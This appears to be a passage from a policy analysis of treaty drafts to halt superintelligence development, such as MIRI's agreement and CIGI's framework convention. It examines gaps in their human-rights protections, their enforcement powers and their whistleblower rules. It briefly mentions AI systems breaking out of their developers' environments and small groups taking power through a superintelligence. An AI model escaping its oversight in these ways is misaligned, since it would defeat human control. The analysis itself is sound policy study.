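6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 1/24 of the amount that would require a report. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster the agreement leaves unmonitored, could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, the chips would finish this job in under eight hours.

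Reading a whole country's messages would take many more chips, and the service would have to keep them in a declared facility. Under Article VII, inspectors there would continuously check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited activities such as large-scale training. They might also require the operator to declare what the chips were being used for. An inspector could then learn that a ministry was reading private messages without having any breach to report.

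Rights could play a slightly larger role in training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which need written approval from a US inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Article IV requires the inspectors to check the training methods against an approved list, but it doesn't limit their reasons for refusing. A US inspector could therefore block a Chinese surveillance model because of its purpose, and a Chinese inspector could do the same to a US model. The Technical Body could also pause a run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which the article doesn't define.

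This discretion is a poor substitute for a rule. An inspector could also use it to hold back a foreign competitor's medical model, and a government whose project was refused could easily retaliate. Inspectors also couldn't stop smaller systems, such as the city-wide face recognition model, because they would never see them.

### Article VIII and research on specialized applications

Article VIII restricts research because a limit on computation would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. In a little over four years at that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP, the bottom of the monitored range.

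The article therefore covers research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A division of the Technical Body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban.

The article would stop or greatly slow improvements to any general language model that a security service relies on for surveillance. It would not hinder improvements to narrow surveillance tools, because its second paragraph permits and encourages application-specific research and development, provided that this work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

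The paragraph's examples are medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling, robotics for specific tasks, and "other specialized applications".

On its plain wording, Article VIII(2) permits and encourages research on, for example, a program that recognizes people on camera by the way they walk. Such a program has a specific application, and making it more accurate would not make any AI system better at reasoning in general.

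A government that objected could argue from the examples that "other specialized applications" may mean only other beneficial ones. Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things of the same kind as the items before it, and most of the items here are sciences with obvious public benefits. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues describe exceptions for "safe, application-specific AI activities" and for uses that benefit society, which supports this reading.

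But the items are also all narrow, and that shared feature fits the article better. The article's declared purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and a narrow project does not threaten that purpose. The item "robotics for specific tasks" does not require the tasks to be good ones. Paragraph 2 also leaves out the words "safe" and "benefits to society." If states negotiated from this text, the commentary would count only as far as they adopted it as part of the record.

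In a note on their definition of AI, Scher and colleagues concede that it may be too broad and suggest refining it to clearly exclude "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems". They evidently mean that such systems could never become a superintelligence, which is true. But image recognition includes face recognition, which police can use to identify protesters from photographs, so it may not be safe for the people it identifies. PauseAI's exception for narrow AI overlooks the same risk.

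The paragraph also doesn't specify who should encourage the research, or how, so it probably creates no duty to fund anything. It covers research and development but not deployment, and no other article governs how a state deploys a narrow system. The division that classifies research can redefine what the article restricts, but adding surveillance to the restrictions to protect privacy would go beyond the article's purpose, so it would presumably require an amendment. Every member of the Executive Council must agree to an amendment, and at first the only members are the United States and China.

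Surveillance that this agreement permits could still violate other treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, and a state that has joined it remains bound by it. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The agreement has no savings clause, but a country could still ban social scoring at home, because none of the fifteen articles requires it to allow every narrow application.

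To close the gap and protect people, the agreement would need a prohibition beginning "No Party shall". A sentence such as "Nothing in this paragraph encourages research on mass surveillance" would only stop governments from citing the agreement in support of such research.

### An undefined list of banned purposes

The closest provision to a use ban is in an appendix on how states might build up to the agreement. In the first of six stages, the US and Chinese heads of state would issue a joint declaration and commit their governments to "Avoid AI use for certain banned purposes". Scher and colleagues do not name the purposes. In the declaration, the heads of state would also promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids, healthcare networks and election systems.

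MIRI's May 2026 summary describes a single commitment not to use AI "for purposes such as cyber attacks against critical infrastructure". The two governments would write the list of banned uses, and either version would let them include social scoring. But MIRI's only example is something each government fears from the other, and neither has a similar reason to ask for limits on how it treats its own citizens.

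The declaration would also come before the treaty and not be part of it. Scher and colleagues call the stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage, and its articles contain no list of banned purposes.

### Rights concerns as a condition for lifting the halt

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and no article states what would have to happen before developers could train larger models again. Scher and colleagues discuss this outside the treaty text. They suggest that leaders might wait for several things:

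- alignment research with a record of success over several years;
- a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution.

World leaders "may also wish" to require progress on unemployment, power concentration, geopolitical destabilization and misuse.

Concerns about power concentration could cover some rights violations, since Scher and colleagues name mass surveillance as one of its causes. But they would miss others. A city council that scored welfare applicants unfairly, for example, would violate their rights without concentrating much power. Concerns about misuse are no more reliable a way to cover rights, because the paper's examples of misuse are cyberattacks and biological weapons.

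Suppose negotiators made the connection explicit. They could write either of these invented clauses:

> No Party shall permit social scoring by public authorities.

> The Executive Council shall not raise the training limit until it finds that no Party permits social scoring by public authorities.

Both clauses concern the same practice, but only the first makes it a violation. If a woman's low score prevents her from buying a train ticket, the first clause puts her government in breach as soon as the treaty takes effect, and other parties can complain. Under the second, the training limit stays the same and she still can't buy a ticket.

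The second clause might eventually help her if her government badly wanted larger models. But a government content with both the halt and the scoring would lose nothing by continuing the scoring. It might even keep the scoring to prolong the halt, while companies in every other country waited.

A state that would refuse to sign a ban on social scoring might accept an exit condition that would apply only in the distant future, so the halt could begin sooner and cover more countries. An exit condition about power concentration could also cover methods of control that no drafter has foreseen.

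A condition for ending the halt suits dangers that only more capable AI would create. If the fear is that a future system could replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation every dictator now needs, the halt prevents that system from existing in the meantime, and the condition matters when the halt ends. But social scoring and face recognition already exist and don't depend on larger models, so the condition would protect people from them years or decades late, if at all.

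Whether power concentration is considered would also depend on the US and Chinese governments. Either could veto a higher training limit until its concerns about power concentration were met. If both preferred to resume training, no article would require them to consider the issue.

### How a rights condition would fare in negotiations

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such an agreement should end. The paper assumes a limit on training computation like MIRI's, with China and the NATO countries as signatories. It calls any condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and proposes four tests for a good one, listed here in Finke's order of importance:

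1. Accuracy: the condition should hold only when states have adequately addressed the risks, even if companies or governments try to manipulate the result.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: governments should keep enough control over their own affairs to remain willing to comply.
3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: earlier treaties should have used similar conditions successfully.

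Finke does not apply these tests to human rights. The paper's examples of risks are rogue AI, military AI, catastrophic misuse such as engineered pandemics, and economic problems such as unemployment. But the tests are general enough to try on the second of the two invented clauses.

Accuracy and verifiability usually conflict, according to Finke, and they do here. The parties could easily check whether each country had passed a law against social scoring, but a government could pass the law, rename its scoring system and keep using it. Inspectors would need access to police and welfare records to find out what officials actually did, and the software might run on ordinary office computers that the agreement doesn't track.

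Sovereignty is probably the hardest test. Finke expects states to resist conditions that let others decide for them, and few subjects are more sensitive than how a government treats its citizens. Finke also warns that if an agreement could end only once a particular state had joined a global AI project, that state would gain considerable influence over keeping the agreement in force. The social scoring clause would give every party the same influence, since any of them could block a higher limit by continuing to score people.

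There is little precedent for any substantive exit condition. Finke reviews nine treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None specifies criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its goal. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Two of the conditions Finke considers could be adapted to rights. One is the absence of AI-related incidents. Finke expects systems at least as powerful as today's would probably remain in use during the halt, so the harm they did would be weak evidence about whether it was safe to go further. Wrongful arrests caused by face recognition could count as incidents. However, Finke suggests measuring the damage through existing liability law, which would not capture legal government surveillance, so the governments that violate rights most might report the fewest incidents.

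The other is a report from each signatory on its plans for advanced AI, including its internal affairs. Governments already send periodic reports to UN human rights bodies, so the procedure would be familiar, but those reports are often late. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted new climate plans by September 2025, though the plans were due in February.

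Finke recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and the signatories would have to agree to them. The conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and "catastrophic societal developments". Finke does not define the last phrase, although the paper elsewhere discusses rapid job losses and disrupted international relations. A permanent dictatorship built on AI would surely qualify. A scoring system that wrongly cut off benefits to a few thousand families probably would not, because most violations of rights are not severe enough to count as "catastrophic".

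Whether an agreement has a fixed term affects how hard a government could bargain over rights. If Finke's signatories could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A government that insisted on a social scoring condition would risk losing the training limit without gaining the condition. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues until the Executive Council changes it. The United States or China could therefore hold out for a rights condition without risking the halt, but no other country could do so unless it joined the Council.

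### The version published with the book

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same purpose as MIRI's agreement. Its preamble, training limits, and definitions of AI and superintelligence are almost identical to those in MIRI's agreement. It likewise describes image recognition as obviously safe. Neither the preamble nor the first seven articles mention human rights.

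The differences that could affect rights mostly concern who makes decisions. The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every party has one vote. It would also have an Executive Council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats shared among the world's regions. Countries concerned about surveillance would have a forum in which to raise it and seek support from others. In MIRI's version, those countries could send recommendations to the Executive Council, which could ignore them.

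Wider membership would not necessarily make a rights condition safer. In the book's version, the Council changes the training limits by a majority of members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could raise the limit even if other governments objected that nobody had dealt with surveillance. MIRI's version gives fewer governments a say but requires consensus, so any one of them can block a change.

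The book's treaty also has looser rules for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers' governments must report these runs, but a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. An official who disliked the purpose of a surveillance model would have to act within that time to stop it, whereas under MIRI's version a US or Chinese inspector could block it by withholding a signature.

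The book's draft protects confidentiality more than MIRI's does. Its agency may not share information about a declared training run unless it finds a violation, whereas MIRI's Technical Body would routinely pass such information to the United States and China. The difference could matter to people whose messages or medical records a developer had used as training data.

### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, the broader plan that Miotti and Bilge co-wrote and the campaign group ControlAI promotes, has no treaty articles to compare line by line. Its first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The main prohibitions concern what AI systems can do, such as improving other AI systems or breaking out of the environment their developers run them in. A program that scores citizens does neither, so these prohibitions are no closer than MIRI's training limits to banning particular uses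 of AI. This comparison covers only the main prohibitions, and the plan might protect rights in some other way.

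## Do the drafts protect people from the treaty's own enforcement?

MIRI's agreement gives whistleblowers detailed protection, but it gives much less to the researchers whom officials would question, track or punish. It gives those researchers no way to appeal. The other drafts contain fewer intrusive measures but also fewer safeguards on enforcement.

### Rights that enforcement could restrict

Enforcing a treaty against building superintelligence requires finding out what people are working on and deterring prohibited work. Both can interfere with rights in the two UN human rights covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights (the ICCPR) and the other on economic, social and cultural rights (the ICESCR).

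| Right | Source | How a strict AI treaty could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | ICCPR, Article 17 | Officials keep track of where researchers work |
| Expression | ICCPR, Article 19 | A researcher may not publish a better training method |
| Scientific freedom | ICESCR, Article 15(3) | A laboratory may not run the experiment at all |
| Movement | ICCPR, Article 12 | Officials stop people leaving a data centre, or a government keeps experts from going abroad |
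| Fair trial | ICCPR, Article 14 | An agency punishes a researcher without a hearing before an independent court |

The United States and China, which would lead MIRI's agreement, have ratified different human rights covenants. The United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992 but has only signed the ICESCR, while China ratified the ICESCR in 2001 but has only signed the ICCPR. So of the two, only the United States has a full covenant duty to protect free expression, and only China has one to respect scientific freedom.

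### Interviews, job tracking and searches

Article IX of MIRI's agreement requires each government to have an agency that stays in contact with researchers working near restricted topics and penalizes anyone who does restricted research. The Technical Body's research division would add international checks. Article X provides for challenge inspections, short-notice visits to suspected sites.

| Measure | Protection in the same articles |
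|---|---|
| The United States and China interview researchers | The researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct |
| Officials monitor researchers' employment | Reports keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible |
| US and Chinese auditors work inside selected high-risk organizations | The same confidentiality rule |
| National agencies penalize restricted research | Penalties must be proportionate to the violation |
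| Officials inspect people leaving a suspected site | Inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the agreement |

An American engineer being questioned by Chinese officials might welcome having a US official in the room. But that official's presence would probably keep her from reporting a secret project run by her own government. The article doesn't mention a lawyer or a right to refuse to answer, even though a careless answer could expose her to penalties.

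Scher and colleagues think tracking is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and the group critical to frontier development in the hundreds. But Article IX covers anyone who has worked on a restricted topic or now works in an "adjacent" area, a term it doesn't define. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ around a million. Scher and colleagues would let states willing to pay for it extend the monitoring to chip designers, and suggest watching the companies might be cheaper. In their commentary, they treat the cost to states as the limit on monitoring and don't consider the burden on the people watched.

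The confidentiality rule in Article IX is meant to protect "the privacy and secrets of individuals and Parties". It governs what goes into reports for the Executive Council but doesn't limit what officials may collect or how long they may keep it. Article X also requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering. A note about an engineer's new job could therefore reach both countries' intelligence services.

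Searches at suspected sites have even fewer limits. Once the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from any party may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Article X doesn't specify whether they may open a cleaner's bag or read her phone. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors check vehicles leaving a site but exempts departing staff and their private cars. A memory card with a model on it is much easier to hide than a chemical weapon, which is a reason to search staff too, but not to leave the searches without rules. The agreement does cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, unless the Council changes the number.

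The draft gives people whose personal information is in training data clearer protection than it gives the engineers who train the models. Under Article IV, the Technical Body's staff may look at a developer's data only under supervision, the facility logs their access, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. The commentary lists health records and banking data among the information to protect.

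The search for existing chips would also affect people outside research. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing data centre operators, hardware vendors and cooling technicians. They also propose tracking chips' locations through software updates, which governments could bundle with essential security patches to encourage owners to install them. Owners who refused the tracking would also have to go without the patches, leaving their chips open to attack.

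### Protection and asylum for whistleblowers

The agreement protects whistleblowers more strongly than any other individuals because they could reveal a secret project that satellites had missed. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system do not protect informants from their own governments.

Article X protects employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith and with credible information. It also covers family members and close associates who help or are at risk. Governments must prevent retaliation such as dismissal, threats, criminal charges, visa cancellation and imprisonment. Contract terms that would silence a whistleblower have no force. People may report anonymously, and the Technical Body and governments may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary.

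Parties must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and arrange safe transit. A 1992 US law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states offers some precedent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, may need a supplement to make clear that AI whistleblowers qualify.

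These are generous terms, but two other provisions undermine them. One requires the Technical Body to withhold nothing from the United States and China. If a technician in China reports a hidden data centre, the Technical Body must protect her identity and also give the Chinese government everything it has received. The sharing rule has no exception. A lawyer could argue that the identity rule overrides it because it is more specific, but a technician deciding whether to risk prison might not want to rely on that argument. Reporting anonymously would help her only if the details in her report didn't reveal who could have known them.

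The agreement makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation, but its Executive Council decides by consensus whether a violation occurred. If the United States or China imprisoned a whistleblower, it could apparently block the finding against itself.

The protection is also limited to people who report violations of the agreement or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. An official who revealed that her government was using the researcher-tracking system to find trade union organizers would probably not count as a protected whistleblower, because no article forbids that use.

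### Whistleblowers and privacy in the other drafts

Miotti and Wasil's treaty is much briefer. Article I defines a whistleblower as someone who reports unlawful or dangerous AI development to the state where it takes place or to a trusted international agency. Article VIII has states establish "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers. It doesn't mention anonymity, asylum or any specific kind of retaliation.

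Someone who discovers a secret military project would therefore have to report it to the government behind it or to an international agency that might not exist yet. MIRI's agreement improves on this by protecting people who report to any party to it, including a foreign government. Neither text protects someone who goes to a newspaper first.

The preamble to Miotti and Wasil's treaty supports efforts to find "privacy-preserving methods of monitoring compliance with hardware regulations". This is a useful aim, since a device that confirms how a chip is being used without revealing the data on it would protect millions of users. Scher and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that inspectors should not see sensitive user data on the chips. But Miotti and Wasil's phrase appears only in the preamble, and it refers to monitoring hardware, not to questioning people.

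Article VIII of Miotti and Wasil's treaty would also make states require civilian developers to share evidence of dangerous development and of suspected noncompliance with the treaty. A developer who had exceeded the compute cap by mistake would have to report herself or break a second rule. Article 14(3)(g) of the ICCPR protects people facing criminal charges from having to testify against themselves, but the draft has no rule on whether prosecutors could use her report.

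The version of MIRI's draft on the book's website describes protected whistleblowers in nearly the same words as the later agreement (Article X) and also calls for proportionate penalties (Article IX). PauseAI's proposal and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty paper contain no comparable provisions.

### Testing the ban on publishing

Article VIII of MIRI's agreement forbids parties from sharing banned research, including by teaching or publishing it. The wording binds states, but the commentary says they would also have to stop private people from sharing it, and suggests that domestic efforts could start with publication and funding.

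A ban on publishing interferes with freedom of expression and usually with scientific freedom, but neither right is absolute under the covenants. Article 19(3) of the ICCPR requires a restriction to have a basis in law and be necessary for one of the listed aims, which include national security and the rights of others. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the ICCPR, also requires restrictions to be proportionate. Article 4 of the ICESCR allows limits that are set out in law, are compatible with the nature of the right, and serve only "the general welfare in a democratic society".

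A researcher who develops software for reading hospital scans might accidentally find a way to train any large model with a tenth of the usual computation, and want to publish it.

**Basis in law.** The agreement requires governments to pass whatever laws the penalties need, so a legal basis would exist. The law must also be precise enough for her to know what it forbids. Article VIII restricts methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. A tenfold saving surely counts as dramatic, but a 20% saving is harder to judge. She could ask the research division, which must answer questions about the boundaries.

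However, the head of the Technical Body can change those boundaries immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. The agreement doesn't require anyone to announce the change before it takes effect, so a paper that was legal on Monday could be illegal on Tuesday. Article 15 of the ICCPR would protect a researcher who published the paper on Monday from criminal punishment for doing so. It is less clear whether she would have to take it down.

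Preventing human extinction would be a legitimate aim because it would protect both national security and everyone's right to life. A state that had joined this agreement would already have accepted that the danger is real, though other governments might not. The Human Rights Committee still expects a state to show a direct and immediate connection between the particular publication and the threat. Such a connection is plausible for a publication describing a tenfold saving, but much less so for a lecture on how current models work.

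**Necessity.** Scher and colleagues have a good argument for restricting research, and it is partly about privacy. On the estimate they use, that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored must shrink at the same rate. It starts at 16 H100 chips, and it would reach a single chip when

16 / 3ᵗ = 1, so t = log 16 / log 3 ≈ 2.5 years

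According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. At the same rate, home computers would come within the limit one to two years later. Inspecting them would be far more intrusive than restricting the work of a few thousand specialists. Scher and colleagues doubt that such inspections would be possible and consider them morally undesirable. The estimated rate may be too high for a world in which developers could no longer run large experiments, but even at half that rate the problem would arise within a decade.

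This supports some control over her discovery, but it doesn't show that a complete publication ban is the mildest measure that would work. The division could let her publish the medical results without the training method, or delay the paper while it assessed the risk. The agreement already has a milder category, controlled research, which officials monitor and review but don't forbid. A ban could also delay alignment research if safety researchers needed the method for their own experiments.

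A narrow ban is easier to defend as proportionate, and the agreement's ban is narrower than the one in the earlier version that accompanied the book. Article VIII of that version restricted any improvement to frontier methods that made AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, which could cover a paper on running an existing chatbot more cheaply. The later wording excludes many such papers, although the words "significantly" and "dramatically" make its boundary less certain.

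Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. That law also made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anybody thought of it, whether or not they worked for the government. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violated freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues also cite US export controls on cryptography as a precedent. Those controls limited private use of a technology that people now rely on to protect their messages and bank accounts. That is a reason to worry about how long a research ban might last.

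The ban has a legitimate aim and is plausibly necessary for the most dangerous methods. But as drafted, it could change too suddenly to meet the requirement of a clear legal basis, and without independent review nobody could check whether it was proportionate in her case. Both faults would be fairly easy to fix.

A government might try to avoid the test by declaring an emergency. Article 4 of the ICCPR lets a state suspend some rights, including free expression, when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. But the Human Rights Committee treats such measures as temporary, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades.

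### Crimes against humanity and assumed intent

In a footnote on penalties, which is not part of the agreement itself, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) defines such crimes as acts like murder, enslavement and torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

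If a person knowingly risked killing everyone, the charge would match the scale of the crime, and courts in many countries could try someone who had fled. But the phrase "at the expense of" is ambiguous. It might require that the researcher knew the system would harm people, or only that superintelligence would in fact harm them. Many people who want to build superintelligence believe they can make it safe and beneficial. On the broader reading, an honest mistake about this disputed technical question could make them guilty of one of the gravest crimes in international law.

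Article II makes this more worrying because any AI development that breaks the training limits without the Technical Body's authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Between states, this assumption is useful because it prevents long arguments about motives. But if a government copied it into criminal law, a student who exceeded a limit through a programming error would have to prove that she hadn't meant to build a superintelligence. Article 14(2) of the ICCPR gives defendants the right to be presumed innocent until the prosecution proves them guilty. A sentence limiting the assumption to disputes between states would solve the problem.

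The gravest charge might come with the strongest protections for defendants. The International Criminal Court gives them a right to a lawyer, a presumption of innocence and an appeal. Article IX doesn't mention any of these for the ordinary penalties that national agencies would impose. The court would have limited reach over the two leading countries, since neither has joined it.

### No appeal for individuals

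Article XI of MIRI's agreement lets any party raise a concern about another. The other party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, and the Executive Council can then help settle the matter. An individual can't use this procedure. Researchers may ask the research division to explain or change the boundaries of restricted research, but the agreement creates no independent body to review a refusal. Miotti and Wasil's Article XII also deals only with disputes between states.

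One defence is that treaties of this kind normally leave individual appeals to national courts, and nothing in MIRI's agreement stops a country from allowing them. If a US agency fined an American researcher for publishing, she could presumably sue. But a national court might have no power over an international body that had classified her paper as banned research. The defence is also very weak for countries without independent courts.

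In 2001, the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list of suspected terrorists, and states froze his assets without giving him a hearing. The European Court of Justice annulled the EU's measures against him in 2008, partly because he had had no chance to defend himself. The Council created an ombudsperson the following year to review requests for removal from the list. Miotti and Wasil's treaty could lead to people being denied a hearing in the same way, because Article II(5) requires states to report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI, including individuals, to the Council.

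The agreement covers the use of force in somewhat more detail. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, attack the hardware. An airstrike on a data centre could kill the people working there. The action must be "necessary and proportionate", and the state must publicly explain it and limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but the consensus rule would apparently let the United States or China block a finding against itself. In the book's version, Article XII also required the Council to report to a conference of all the parties, so other governments would at least have heard its conclusions.

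### The authoritarianism objection

All this supports the broader objection that a government could use the treaty to control its own people. It would have a list of experts, a legal reason to watch them and the power to suppress their work. It could also tell critics that an international agreement required this.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralized AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they again list "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the agreement's disadvantages, but maintain that the current course carries more risk.

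Scher and colleagues reply mainly by comparing the agreement with what could happen without it. Whoever built and controlled a superintelligence might gain economic, military and technological power that nobody could challenge. They expect that a private company would probably build it, perhaps with government agencies, and that one to ten people would control it. Those people could establish a permanent dictatorship. The agreement would prevent this and give the world time to prepare better institutions.

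Comparing the two dangers doesn't answer the objection. Even if the agreement made dictatorship less likely overall, the engineer being interviewed would still have no right to a lawyer. The comparison also leaves out a third option, the same agreement with better safeguards. A right of appeal wouldn't help anybody build a superintelligence, so the danger of superintelligence is no reason to omit one.

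The reply also fits awkwardly with MIRI's main argument. A small group can rule through a superintelligence only if it can control it, and MIRI thinks that with present methods the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without the agreement there is a 60% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, a 10% chance that they can control it, and a 50% chance that they then use it to rule permanently. The chance of such a dictatorship is

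0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%

If the chance of control were 50%, the result would be 15%. The more pessimistic one is about alignment, the less the agreement reduces the risk of dictatorship, and the more its defence depends on preventing extinction. That defence may well be sufficient, since extinction would end every right, but it does not address authoritarianism. A defender could add that a permanent world dictatorship would be much worse than abuses in a few countries, so even a small reduction in that risk would matter a great deal.

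Scher and colleagues also point out that governments already have many of these powers. The US government, for example, conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This suggests the agreement would add less new power than critics fear, but it does little to reassure anyone who thinks existing surveillance already goes too far.

Only their last point answers the objection. They say that where the agreement expands a government's power, safeguards such as multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency could reduce the risk of misuse. The agreement contains some multilateral controls, but these mostly protect the United States and China from each other, and the two governments could agree to ignore each other's abuses. The authority over research is fairly narrow as written, except that it covers "adjacent areas", which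 is a broad term. Transparency is the weakest of the three safeguards. States must publicly justify an attack on a data centre, but they don't have to publish how many researchers they have interviewed, tracked or punished.

The draft is only an example, and Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes and negotiators. But it does cancel non-disclosure agreements and arrange travel documents for whistleblowers, so length alone doesn't explain the lack of similar detail for everyone else. The review conferences held every three years wouldn't necessarily correct this, because their task is to check that the parties are fulfilling the agreement's provisions and the purposes in its preamble, neither of which mentions human rights. Negotiators could start with a yearly public count of interviews, searches and penalties in each country, which wouldn't reveal how to build a superintelligence.

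## Which proposals put use bans and catastrophic-risk rules in one text?

No known English-language proposal contains finished treaty articles that both ban uses such as social scoring and limit the most dangerous AI systems. Several proposals from 2024 and 2025 address both subjects, but they either leave use bans for later negotiation or list them as examples to start a discussion. A draft convention from Munich, based on human rights, may be an exception. Its sponsors say it covers prohibited uses, but their summaries mention no duty aimed at frontier AI.

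### The CIGI framework convention

A broad parent treaty could cover both subjects and leave the details to protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, proposes such a treaty. The parties would commit to sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making the biggest decisions about AI through a process that represents everyone. A conference of the parties would then negotiate the protocols. The paper describes what these texts should contain but includes no draft articles.

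It suggests nine protocols, two of which come close to human rights. One would prevent concentrations of power in the control of AI. The other would limit AI "super-persuasion" and protect freedom of thought. International law treats freedom of thought as absolute, so states can't restrict it even in an emergency, though they may restrict privacy for reasons such as national security. A protocol on freedom of thought could therefore be unusually strict, but it would cover systems that change people's minds and wouldn't cover camera networks that record where people go.

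None of the nine topics is surveillance, discrimination or social scoring. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call the topics illustrative and say separate agreements might suit some of them better. So the rights provisions are a topic for later negotiation and have no draft wording.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues include "hyper-surveillance", privacy breaches, algorithmic bias and AI-enabled totalitarianism in their chart of AI risks, and they cite a 2019 finding that at least 75 countries already used AI surveillance tools. In their worst case, nobody can dislodge an oppressive government that relies on AI. They also warn that mass surveillance, adopted as a defence against people who misuse AI, could itself become a global danger.

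### What the "tolerable" and "unacceptable" levels measure

The paper is much more specific about its first protocol, on global public safety. A scientific commission would assess how risky each kind of AI system is, and a political council would set the boundaries between four tiers.

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions |
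| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safeguards lower the risk |

"Tolerable" is stricter than it sounds, since no company or government could build such a system by itself.

Violations of rights don't count towards these levels. The scale measures only risk to global public safety, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate with weaponization and loss of human control. They define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. As a possible reference point, they mention that a nuclear plant's chance of severe core damage typically has to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping somebody start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. The expected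 toll is

100,000,000 / 10,000 = 10,000 deaths a year

Suppose also that a government's scoring system is certain to cut off benefits to five million people a year. That is 500 times as many people, although losing benefits is usually much less serious than dying. The council would never have to weigh the two harms against each other, because the scoring system threatens no global catastrophe and so belongs in tier one, where each government decides whether to regulate it.

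Manipulation is a partial exception, because Cass-Beggs and colleagues count AI-generated misinformation that provokes upheaval, violence and conflict as a form of weaponization. A propaganda system might therefore reach a higher tier because it could start a war, but not because it interfered with freedom of thought.

Like a compute cap, tier three would protect some rights as a side effect, because the joint laboratory could use its systems only to advance "shared global priorities". A security service could still use any tier-one system and, with a licence, a tier-two system.

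The protocol's principles include rights as a limit on the safety rules. Restrictions on AI should do as little damage as possible to other priorities, including privacy and liberty. An engineer could cite this principle against an inspector who wanted to copy all her messages, but it would not help someone challenge a low social score from her government.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose a wide treaty because it would let states recognize the full range of problems and act first on the urgent ones. They would begin with public safety because the harm could be extreme, might be only years away, and is something every society wants to avoid. They think agreement on other subjects may take longer, though governments could negotiate several protocols at once. This explains why a protocol on freedom of thought might have to wait, but not why surveillance isn't among the suggested topics. On a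 strict reading, then, the proposal omits surveillance rather than postponing it.

### The hybrid convention and its red lines

A protocol can take effect long after its parent treaty. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. But the Montreal Protocol on ozone took effect about four months after its parent convention. A country can also join a parent treaty and refuse its protocols. Under CIGI's plan, a government that watches its citizens closely could help shape global AI policy while staying out of the protocol on freedom of thought.

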